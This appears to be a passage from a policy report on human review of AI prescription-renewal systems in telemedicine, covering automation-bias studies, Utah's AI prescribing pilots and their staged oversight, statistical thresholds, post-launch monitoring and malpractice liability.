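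A real service would probably do better than these figures suggest. Participants got feedback after every case, and people are likely to reject more advice when they learn that half of it is wrong. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. They recruited through a paid online panel without checking anyone's license, and most participants were nurses, who don't usually make the final diagnosis. The figures are more useful for illustrating the risk than for estimating how a telemedicine physician would perform.

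### Why the rates differ so much

Other experiments have found much lower and much higher rates. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts estimated the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. They gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%, and earlier research in several specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

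Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The pathology figure includes only people who were right on their own and then changed their minds. Choudhury and colleagues counted everyone who accepted wrong advice, including those who would have made the same mistake without it. A service needs the first measure to find out whether the AI causes errors, and the second to find out how many errors reach patients. The first requires recording the physician's answer before she sees the AI's.

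How researchers present the AI also matters. Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions and told the radiologists they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product before the errors began. A telemedicine service creates similar conditions if its AI performs well for months and then fails on an unusual patient.

Clinicians may also be more careful when the work is real. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs than in studies where online workers judged things they knew little about. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's answers. That is a fair criticism of the laboratory evidence, but a physician with hundreds of renewals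 to approve may also have little reason to check each one.

Expertise seems to help clinicians catch the AI's errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that experts and people more confident in their own ability were less likely to follow wrong advice. But experts can also be too reluctant to accept good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for disease in the esophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially likely to change to a wrong answer. Hiring senior physicians may therefore reduce missed errors but increase the number of correct decisions overturned.

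### Tests in remote care

Few experiments have tested whether clinicians catch an AI's errors in telemedicine. The closest is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 Spanish family physicians spoke online with simulated patients. The AI made enough errors on its own, so the researchers didn't insert any. They also ran the AI in consultations where the physician couldn't see it, to measure how often physicians made the same mistakes without it.

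Physicians' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the AI caused fewer than a third of the shared mistakes, and most of the others came from cases that misled both the AI and the physician. A reviewer is a poor safeguard in such cases because she would find the wrong diagnosis convincing even without the AI.

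Physicians with AI did about eight percentage points worse than unassisted physicians in the easiest quarter of cases and 44 points better in the hardest. This should worry a service that limits its AI to simple cases. The result may be partly an artifact, because the researchers called a case easy if unassisted physicians had done well on it, and some of those physicians will have been lucky. The cases were also unusually difficult overall, and one author is affiliated with the AI's manufacturer.

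The sore throat study mentioned earlier, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, doesn't show whether clinicians catch errors because it included only correct advice. The g-AMIE study didn't insert known errors either. No published trial seems to have used known errors to test the main task in this kind of service, which is approving an AI's prescription from a written summary.

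### Whether training and explanations help

Faulty advice still affected the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, all of whom had taken the 20-hour AI course. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse. Practice with feedback doesn't guarantee improvement either. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI had been right, but participants' trust fell only slightly over 21 cases, even though the AI was wrong in more than half of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians also struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, though they had much less information about each patient than they would have in practice.

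Showing clinicians why an AI reached its answer once seemed an obvious way to help them spot bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Bonta cited in support of California's bill. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the AI had used.

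Accurate AI with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points. But when clinicians used a systematically biased model, they did worse than they had without AI, and the explanations didn't correct this. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how some of the explanations plainly showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density.

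Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) later tested written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, giving 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 points higher than the group without AI and seven points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis alone.

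It is less clear whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw only a diagnosis. Some of the improvement may have come from the AI's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. But the improvement persisted after the researchers adjusted for this, so the reasoning may have given radiologists the confidence to accept correct answers.

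Radiologists did much worse with lists. Those who saw five options followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from thinking of anything else. The AI made mistakes on different cases in each format, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, developers who choose a list to meet the FDA's criteria, which favor a list of options, should test whether physicians can reject all the options.

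*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images to explain the predictions raised it only slightly more, to 88.5%, and that gain could be due to chance.

### Whether confidence scores and warnings help

A confidence score is the AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, a scoring system reduced the share of AI diagnoses that clinicians overrode from 88% to 33%. Clinicians overrode only 1.7% of diagnoses with confidence scores of 90% to 99%. Override rates measure agreement with the AI, so clinicians may also have accepted some high-confidence mistakes, although the study presents the reduction as a success. For example, an AI could give a high confidence score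 to renewing a patient's lisinopril if its data didn't show that her kidneys were failing.

The most promising result comes from warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the trial in Pakistan, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

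The trial can't show which part of the warning worked. Other models may also detect a deliberately inserted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. If the patient never mentioned her potassium supplement, all three models would read the same incomplete summary and might all show green. A service therefore still needs fixed rules to detect missing facts, even if a second model can check the AI's reasoning.

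Another possibility is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Cedars-Sinai's AI similarly gives no recommendation for uncertain cases. In a 2025 study, Jabbour and colleagues hid the wrong predictions from about half the clinicians and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. These clinicians were 55% accurate on the conditions the model got wrong, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for clinicians without AI. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance.

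But hiding predictions changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The problem occurred mostly among clinicians who had never used such tools, but the study was too small to be sure of this. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would be less reliable at hiding incorrect ones.

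In telemedicine, a message such as "no recommendation" could make a physician less worried about a patient when she should be more worried. It would be better to tell her why the AI stopped and what she needs to check, for example "no kidney test on record since 2023".

Making it easy to reject the AI's advice may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If approving a renewal takes one click and refusing it takes a form and a phone call, clinicians will approve some wrong renewals just because refusing takes more work.

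### Running a test before launch

A telemedicine service can build its own test from invented patient cases. Clinicians who won't take the test should first agree on the right decision for each case. The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, such as an omitted symptom, an examination finding nobody observed or an old dose. In one version of the lisinopril renewal, the patient could say "we're trying for a baby" in the transcript but the summary could leave it out, so a physician who reads only the summary will approve the renewal.

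In another version, the AI never asks about potassium supplements, and the right decision is to contact the patient. The service needs an actor to answer the phone, because otherwise the test would only measure how well physicians read. It should also count requests for necessary information separately from refused renewals.

The service can put these cases in the reviewers' ordinary queue and block any prescription for an invented patient. It should never put a deliberate error into a real patient's case. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones they are. If half the cases contain errors, reviewers will soon look for them harder than usual, so an error in two of every 100 cases gives a more realistic result. At that rate, a physician who reviews 100 cases a day would see 40 errors in 20 working days.

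Results from small tests are uncertain. If she catches 24 of those 40 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Accurately measuring how often she overturns correct recommendations is even more important. If she overturns 6 of 300, or 2%, her true rate could be about 1% or about 4%. In the earlier example, where the AI makes 50 errors and she catches 30, review would reduce the total from 50 to about 30 at 1% but increase it to about 58 at 4%. The service wouldn't yet know whether her review was helping, so it should combine results from several reviewers or extend the test.

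The test should also have physicians decide some cases with the AI's recommendation hidden. If they miss an error just as often without the recommendation, the cause is probably missing information or a hard case, so a warning about automation bias won't help.

### Loss of skill

An inserted-error test measures how well a clinician reviews the AI's output now. It doesn't test whether using AI for a year will make her worse at working without it, which could harm patients for whom no AI is available.

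The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study summarized by HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors started using AI for some of their patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% after. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

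The researchers concluded that regular use of AI might make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Their study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload could also make doctors miss more adenomas, and doctors may have used the AI only for certain patients. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which makes a simple change in the mix of patients a less likely explanation.

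By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes their findings as a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors may learn from an AI that keeps pointing out growths they would have missed. Both learning and deskilling are plausible, and which effect is stronger may depend on whether doctors still search for growths themselves or wait for the AI to mark something.

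Telemedicine reviewers use different skills from endoscopists. A physician who approves AI-written summaries all day gets no practice at asking a vague patient the right follow-up question, so that skill may be the first to fade. A service could test this by having its physicians interview actors playing patients, without AI, before launch and every six months afterward, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who don't use the AI. Without that comparison, the service couldn't be sure that the AI caused any decline, which is also a limitation of the study by Budzyń and colleagues.

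### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't catch errors reliably or know when to override the algorithm. The policies then give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because a person is supposedly checking them.

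Green wrote about government decisions, but medicine has a similar problem. A software maker can qualify for the American exemption for decision support without showing that professionals catch the software's mistakes. If they catch few, the exemption has let a weaker product reach patients because of a safeguard that doesn't work. The reviewing physician may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of noticing.

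Green would shift the burden of proof to the organization, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and then show evidence that the proposed oversight works. For a telemedicine service, this would mean running an inserted-error test before launch and publishing the results. If clinician review failed the test, the service would have to improve the AI, narrow the category of cases or drop the plan, because adding another approval step wouldn't be enough.

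The reply to Green is that catching errors is only part of a clinician's job. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* cites a World Health Organization principle that final decisions should remain with humans. Under that principle, the clinician's authority is valuable in itself. Clinicians can also add context the AI lacks, as the Cedars-Sinai physicians did when a patient's story changed. Experiments with written cases probably underestimate what clinicians add, because the story in a written case can't change.

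Getting consent is also part of the clinician's job. No guideline can determine whether a patient with a mild cough from lisinopril would rather put up with it or switch drugs. AI can explain the options too, but some patients want a person to do it. About one in seven patients in the British skin cancer study didn't agree to let AI decide, so a service that gave patients no choice would override the wishes of a sizable minority.

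Patients and regulators can also question a clinician about a decision. Software can produce explanations too, but Spitzer and colleagues point out that these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A physician's explanation can also be mistaken or self-serving, but she can be held accountable for it, and she can change the decision during the call.

These benefits depend on contact between the clinician and the patient. They are a good reason to have a physician on a video call with the AI's advice in front of her, but a much weaker reason to have one who approves renewals from a queue without speaking to anyone. That physician learns nothing beyond the AI's output, and the patient can't ask her anything. In that arrangement, Green's objection is hard to answer unless the service can show that she catches more errors, or more dangerous ones, than she adds.

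## Launching in stages and monitoring the service

A test built from invented cases can't include problems nobody thought of, so some problems appear only when real patients use the service. Launching in stages limits how many patients such a problem can affect. The service starts with few patients and close review, then relaxes its restrictions if the results are good. Utah's pilots also launch in stages, but they relax the clinician's review to the point that, in later stages, a clinician no longer makes each final decision.

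### Doctronic's drug list and phases

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took effect in October 2025 for 12 months, and the pilot began that December, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The agreement listed 192 drugs and supplements that the AI could renew, from lisinopril and metformin to vitamin E. The list was meant to leave out short courses of antibiotics, along with controlled substances and the other exclusions mentioned earlier. Several Utah-licensed physicians or pharmacists reviewed it before launch and had some riskier drugs removed, according to the office's May memorandum. Some of the remaining drugs, such as benzonatate for coughs and ondansetron for nausea, are not usually long-term treatments.

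Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and a physician reviews all of them afterward. Physicians then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be far less review than the signed agreement requires.

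The state later changed the condition for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each medication group, according to published answers from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Each group now advances separately and needs the office's approval. Becker's Hospital Review reported a rule of 250 per class as early as January 2026, so the change may date from around the launch.

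The old rule was weak because it required physicians to review only 250 prescriptions across 192 drugs, an average of fewer than two per drug. The AI could have started renewing blood thinners by itself after physicians had reviewed 250 renewals of only blood pressure and cholesterol drugs.

The new rule has a milder form of the same weakness. The agreement lists drugs in nine classes, and one class consists of aspirin, clopidogrel, ticagrelor, apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the state's groups match these classes, 250 renewals of aspirin and clopidogrel would be enough to release all five drugs. A service can avoid this by also setting a minimum for each of the riskier drugs.

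Because drug groups advance separately, a pharmacist may have to ask about the particular drug to find out whether a physician has approved a renewal.

The state also removed butalbital and flecainide, which leaves 190 items. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about drugs on the list. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide.

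### The licensing board's demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Besides its clinical objections, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the professional licensing division argued that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill decision. They added that practicing clinicians had vetted the pilot and that the board's role was advisory. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

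This was a good answer in April, but it depended entirely on prior review, which the second phase removes. The state will need a different answer to the board's clinical objections before it lets any group of drugs advance.

Doctronic's founders argued in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* that the AI needs to be safer than the present system, in which patients go without medicine because they can't get a timely renewal. They said the company would "earn the right to operate fully autonomously" by proving that it should. The comparison is fair, but it requires knowing how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have gone without their drugs and how many would have seen a doctor.

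The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, lists changes to the pilot, including third-party validation of the reported data and better arrangements for health records. It also contains a request for the board's help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### Whether the pilot continued after October 2026

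Fierce Healthcare seems to have published the last public account of the pilot's progress in about August 2026, when it reported that the pilot was in its first phase. The agreement's 12-month term ended on October 24. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had to decide on any continuation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a decision. The pilot's status is therefore uncertain, and nothing public suggests that any drug group has moved to the second phase.

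Two reports should show whether the agreement ended. The office must report to the Legislature before November 30 each year on the agreements in place. If the agreement did end, Doctronic had to send the office a final report within 30 days, covering harm to users, complaints and any legal action. Before relying on an AI renewal, a pharmacist or health system can check the agreement's term in the office's list of authorized pilots.

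### The first five months' results

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget, quoting the state's data sheet, reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
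|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Overall, the AI and physicians agreed in about 85% of cases. In 87 of the disagreements, the AI escalated a simple case unnecessarily, so a patient waited and a physician spent time on it. In the other 65, the AI would have renewed the prescription, but the physician wanted more information first.

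Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, but not the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

At least one physician approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. That figure would have been about 99% if the second physicians had objected at the ordinary rate of 9% to the cases the first physicians had objected to. They cleared only about two-thirds of those cases, so some evidently troubled both physicians. At these rates, about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals would have had neither physician's approval. In the second phase, the AI would send those 22 to the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

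Neither news report gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there were 100 requests, the true rate of agreement with recommended renewals could plausibly be from 83% to 97%, and if there were 1,000, from about 89% to 93%. A regulator should publish the number of cases along with the percentage, since anyone deciding whether 91% is good enough needs both.

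### Why the company's physicians are weak evidence

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments. They work for a company that wants to reach the next phase, which could bias even honest reviewers. They were also judging decisions the AI had already made from information it had gathered, so they could easily overlook whatever it had missed.

The state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable point in the company's favor. If physicians often disagree over whether a renewal needs a new blood test, no AI could agree with all of them. But even with equal agreement rates, two physicians may disagree mainly over borderline cases, while the AI may disagree with them because it has overlooked something obvious.

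Doctronic also rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported after about three months that the worst rating was "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings cover only mistakes the physicians noticed.

The state has started an independent review. The most useful version would give outside physicians the patients' full medical records but not the AI's recommendations, and would include renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved as well as those they questioned. It would also follow some patients to learn their outcomes. The office admits that it doesn't know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients, so even a good result might not apply to everyone with a prescription.

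### Review stages in the other pilots

Utah's other pilots also begin with prior review. The table lists the terms for Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health. Legion's terms come from the Utah Department of Commerce. The size of Nolla's stages comes from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and its conditions for advancing come from Holland & Knight.

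| Pilot | Prior review | Review of every case afterward | Continuing sample | Required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No minimum agreement rate in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
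| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, with two physicians reviewing each prescription | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

August AI's prescribers likewise start by reviewing refills before they reach patients, and later move to reviewing them afterward. Expect Fitness, whose AI drafts pelvic floor exercise plans, has physical therapists review the plans in its first phase. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce oversight.

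Nolla's first stage is the strictest because two physicians must approve each prescription. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Doctronic's agreement names the measures the company will track but sets no minimum agreement rate. One measure is the share of requests the AI approves, which is a poor measure of safety because the software can raise it by refusing fewer requests.

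Whether a company passes also depends on how it counts agreement. Doctronic would fail both Nolla's test and Legion's at 91%, but with the second physicians included, its 97% would pass Nolla's and still fail Legion's. Nolla's figure could vary too. If each of its two physicians agrees with the AI in 96% of cases but they object to different cases, both agree in only 92%. The rule needs to specify, before the pilot starts, whether one physician's objection makes a case count as a disagreement.

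### What the thresholds can prove

Suppose physicians agree with the AI in 95 of its first 100 cases, which is exactly Nolla's minimum. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is about 89% to 98%, so the true agreement rate could be above the minimum or well below it.

A company can therefore advance or fail to advance by chance. An AI whose true agreement rate is 92% would agree in at least 95 of 100 cases about 18% of the time, while one whose true rate is 96% would fall short about 21% of the time. A service that wants to be confident that the true rate is at least 95% should require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 95%, which takes more cases or a higher score.

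Legion's test is harder to pass by luck. Exceeding 98% agreement in 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. With four, the true agreement rate would probably be between 96% and 99.6%.

Rare harms are harder to rule out. If a serious event happens at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

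*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Result | Highest true rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| No serious event in 250 cases | 1.2% |
| No missed hard stop in 20 cases that should have triggered one | 14% |
| No missed hard stop in 4 such cases | 53% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious events in 10,000 renewals. The true rate is probably much lower for drugs like lisinopril, but 250 cases without a serious event are too few to show that. The calculation also assumes that the service hears about every event. If it hears about only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2.4%.

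The rate of missed hard stops can be measured only in patients who should trigger one. In an invented example, 4% of acne patients give an answer that should stop the AI. Nolla's first 100 patients would then include about four of them, and an AI that misses half of all hard stops could still catch all four by chance. By the end of the second stage, after 500 patients, there would be about 20. Showing that the AI misses fewer than 1% of hard stops would take about 300 such patients, or 7,500 patients overall at that rate.

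No service can wait for that many. Before launch, it should test the hard stops with several hundred invented patients, including some who answer vaguely or change their answers. It should then use the real cases to look for situations the test missed.

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but repeat customers make that less accurate. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Three renewals for one patient rely on the same medical history, which may be missing the same fact each time, so they provide less evidence than one renewal for each of three patients. Doctronic's original agreement counted patients and the amended rule counts prescriptions, but a service should count both.

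### Giving up prior review

The Utah office maintains that a licensed physician still signs and approves every refill, either directly or through the protocol physicians set for the AI. Approval through a protocol resembles a standing order, which lets a nurse give flu vaccines without asking a doctor about each patient. Standing orders are an accepted part of medicine, so the idea isn't unreasonable.

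But a physician who approves a protocol decides only how to treat a type of patient. In Utah's second and third phases, the AI decides whether a particular patient should keep taking lisinopril, even though a physician's name is on the prescription. A service that promises patients a clinician will make the final decision therefore can't use either phase.

A service that keeps prior review can still launch in stages by relaxing other limits. The AI might first run silently while physicians handle renewals as usual, so that the service can compare their decisions without affecting anyone. The service could then show the AI's work to a few reviewers for one group of drugs, and later add more drugs, patients and reviewers. Reviewers might also spend less time on the simplest cases if tests show that they still catch the errors. Keeping prior review costs more than Utah's model because physician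 time grows with the number of patients, and this added cost is the main argument for giving it up.

A regulator may decide that this burden is too great for a low-risk cream or a well-tolerated tablet. It should base that decision on evidence about patients' health, since agreement between physicians and the AI in the first phase shows only how often the physicians would have intervened.

### Finding harm after launch

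Doctronic has to report complaints and any adverse outcome of a renewal that it learns about. But a patient who faints because her blood pressure is too low may go to an emergency department and never tell the company. At about three months, the Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. That is mildly reassuring, but a service that doesn't contact its patients will miss some harm.

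The service could message every patient two weeks after a renewal and telephone a random sample of those who don't answer. Where patients consent, it could also check hospital records for falls, bleeding or kidney injury. It should compare the results with those of similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs, because some people on blood pressure drugs will faint regardless of who approves the prescription.

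The Utah office requires Nolla and Expect Fitness to report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Doctronic's signed agreement sets no such deadline for individual events.

Monthly samples find common errors better than rare ones. In an invented example, a service issues 2,000 renewals a month, and ten are dangerous. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten, and a 5% sample about a 60% chance. Over three months, the 10% sample will almost certainly include at least one dangerous renewal, but by then 30 patients will have received one. The service can do better by reviewing all renewals of its riskier drugs and taking a smaller random sample of the rest.

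Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every patient interaction. This could find some errors quickly, but not those caused by facts missing from the conversation.

### Outside audits and results by patient group

Utah's care pathway pilots, including Nolla's, are subject to outside audits. Auditing firms and academic health organizations review decision logs with patients' identities removed and try to get past the systems' safeguards. The audits are a good check on whether a company reported its figures honestly and whether its hard stops work, but a weaker one on whether the prescriptions were right, because a log contains only what the AI collected. For some cases, the auditors need to see the patient's medical record or talk to the patient.

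An average can also look good when a minority of patients receives poor care. If 900 of 1,000 patients use the service in English and 100 use it in Spanish, and physicians agree with the AI in 92% of the English cases but only 80% of the Spanish ones, overall agreement is still about 91%. Such a gap is realistic because people have described multilingual support to the Utah office as a benefit of the pilot, and a mistranslated symptom could easily affect a renewal.

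Breaking the results down by group leaves fewer cases in each, so the estimates are less certain. Agreement in 80 of 100 Spanish cases is compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 87%, though even the top of that range is below the English figure. The office plans to study effects on specific populations in a later phase. It would be safer to study them in the first phase, while a physician can still correct the AI's mistakes before they reach patients. For acne, the equivalent check is whether the software scores severity equally well on dark and light skin.

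### When the software changes

Evidence from one version of the software may not apply to the next. If a company updates its AI after 180 of 250 reviewed renewals, the final figure combines results from two versions. The log should record the version used for every case, and if an update affects decisions about a drug, the count for that drug should restart.

Adjustments that improve the figures also need checking. After the first results, Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. Suppose the company did so for the 1,000 requests in the earlier table, with these invented results. The AI now correctly approves renewals for 80 of the 87 patients it used to escalate needlessly, but it also approves renewals that a physician would have questioned for ten of the 193 patients who needed one. Overall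 agreement still rises from 85% to 92%. A service should therefore report wrongly approved renewals separately and treat any increase as a reason to undo the change.

Small samples can't detect gradual deterioration quickly. If physicians normally disagree with 18 of 200 sampled renewals a month, they will disagree with 24 or more in roughly one month out of ten by chance. The fixed test cases used to check each new version can show a decline sooner because they don't vary from month to month.

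### Returning to full review, or closing

After a severe event, Nolla's AI must stop prescribing on its own, and physicians must again review every case in advance. Doctronic's agreement leaves more to the state's discretion. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand more reports and a plan, and an inadequate plan voids the agreement.

Discretion is useful when something unexpected happens, but a company and its regulator may both hesitate to stop a popular service. Stopping is easier if they have agreed beforehand on what would trigger it. The table suggests some triggers that a service could adopt.

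| Event | Immediate response | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm that a renewal may have caused | Full prior review, and no AI renewals of that drug | An outside clinician finds the cause and the service corrects it |
| A missed hard stop | Full prior review of every drug the rule covers | The corrected rule passes a test with invented patients |
| Dispensing records unavailable | The AI stops recommending renewals | The records are back and staff have checked recent cases |
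| More wrongly approved renewals than the agreed limit | Full prior review of that drug group | A new set of reviewed cases meets the limit |

A service can return to full review only if it has enough reviewers. In the earlier staffing example, reviewing 1,000 requests a day took 50 hours of physician time. Reviewing a 10% sample takes five, so a service that returns to full review has to find the other 45 hours the same day. A company that has cut its staff to suit the sample will have to turn patients away or rush the reviews. The regulator should ask for a written plan, with reviewers' names and hours, before it allows sampled review.

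A service that keeps prior review throughout avoids this problem, but it should still close if its reviewers keep missing planted errors or if its patients end up no better off than those who wait for an ordinary appointment.

Closing a service suddenly could leave patients without their drugs. The service should first stop accepting new patients, then tell existing ones when their supply will run out and have clinicians arrange another prescriber for those who can't safely wait. The next doctor will need to know what the AI renewed and what the patient told it. Utah exempted Doctronic's AI from the telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although the company promised to log every decision. A service should give patients copies of their answers and renewals as they go, so they have them if it closes.

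## Settling who is responsible for errors

Even a service that launches carefully and keeps prior review will sometimes harm a patient, and someone will have to pay for the harm. In an invented case, the patient renewing lisinopril types that a hospital sent her home last month with spironolactone, a heart drug. Together the two drugs can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, so doctors who prescribe both check the patient's blood. The hospital gave her the tablets directly, so the dispensing record doesn't show them. The AI leaves the new drug out of its summary and recommends renewal. A physician reads the summary but not the transcript and approves a 90-day supply. Three weeks later the patient collapses. She recovers, but her hospital bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

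The patient could sue the physician, the telehealth company that runs the service, the separate company that makes the software, or all three. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that American law doesn't treat an AI system as a legal person, so it can't be sued or compensate anyone. If the AI made the mistake, the patient has to trace it to a person or a company.

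### What the patient has to prove

Her claim against the physician would be for negligence, which is harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In American law she generally has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of her injury and closely enough connected to it, and that she suffered damage.

Approving a prescription for a patient normally creates a duty of care, so the two sides would mainly argue over whether the physician breached it. The patient's expert witness would say that a careful physician asks about new drugs before renewing lisinopril. The physician's expert would say that doctors rely on summaries all the time, and this one mentioned no new drugs. To prove causation, the patient has to show that proper care would have prevented her injury. She has a good case on this point, because she had only four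 tablets left and a blood test would probably have shown the problem.

A German patient would have to prove much the same things, but would have to persuade different people. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

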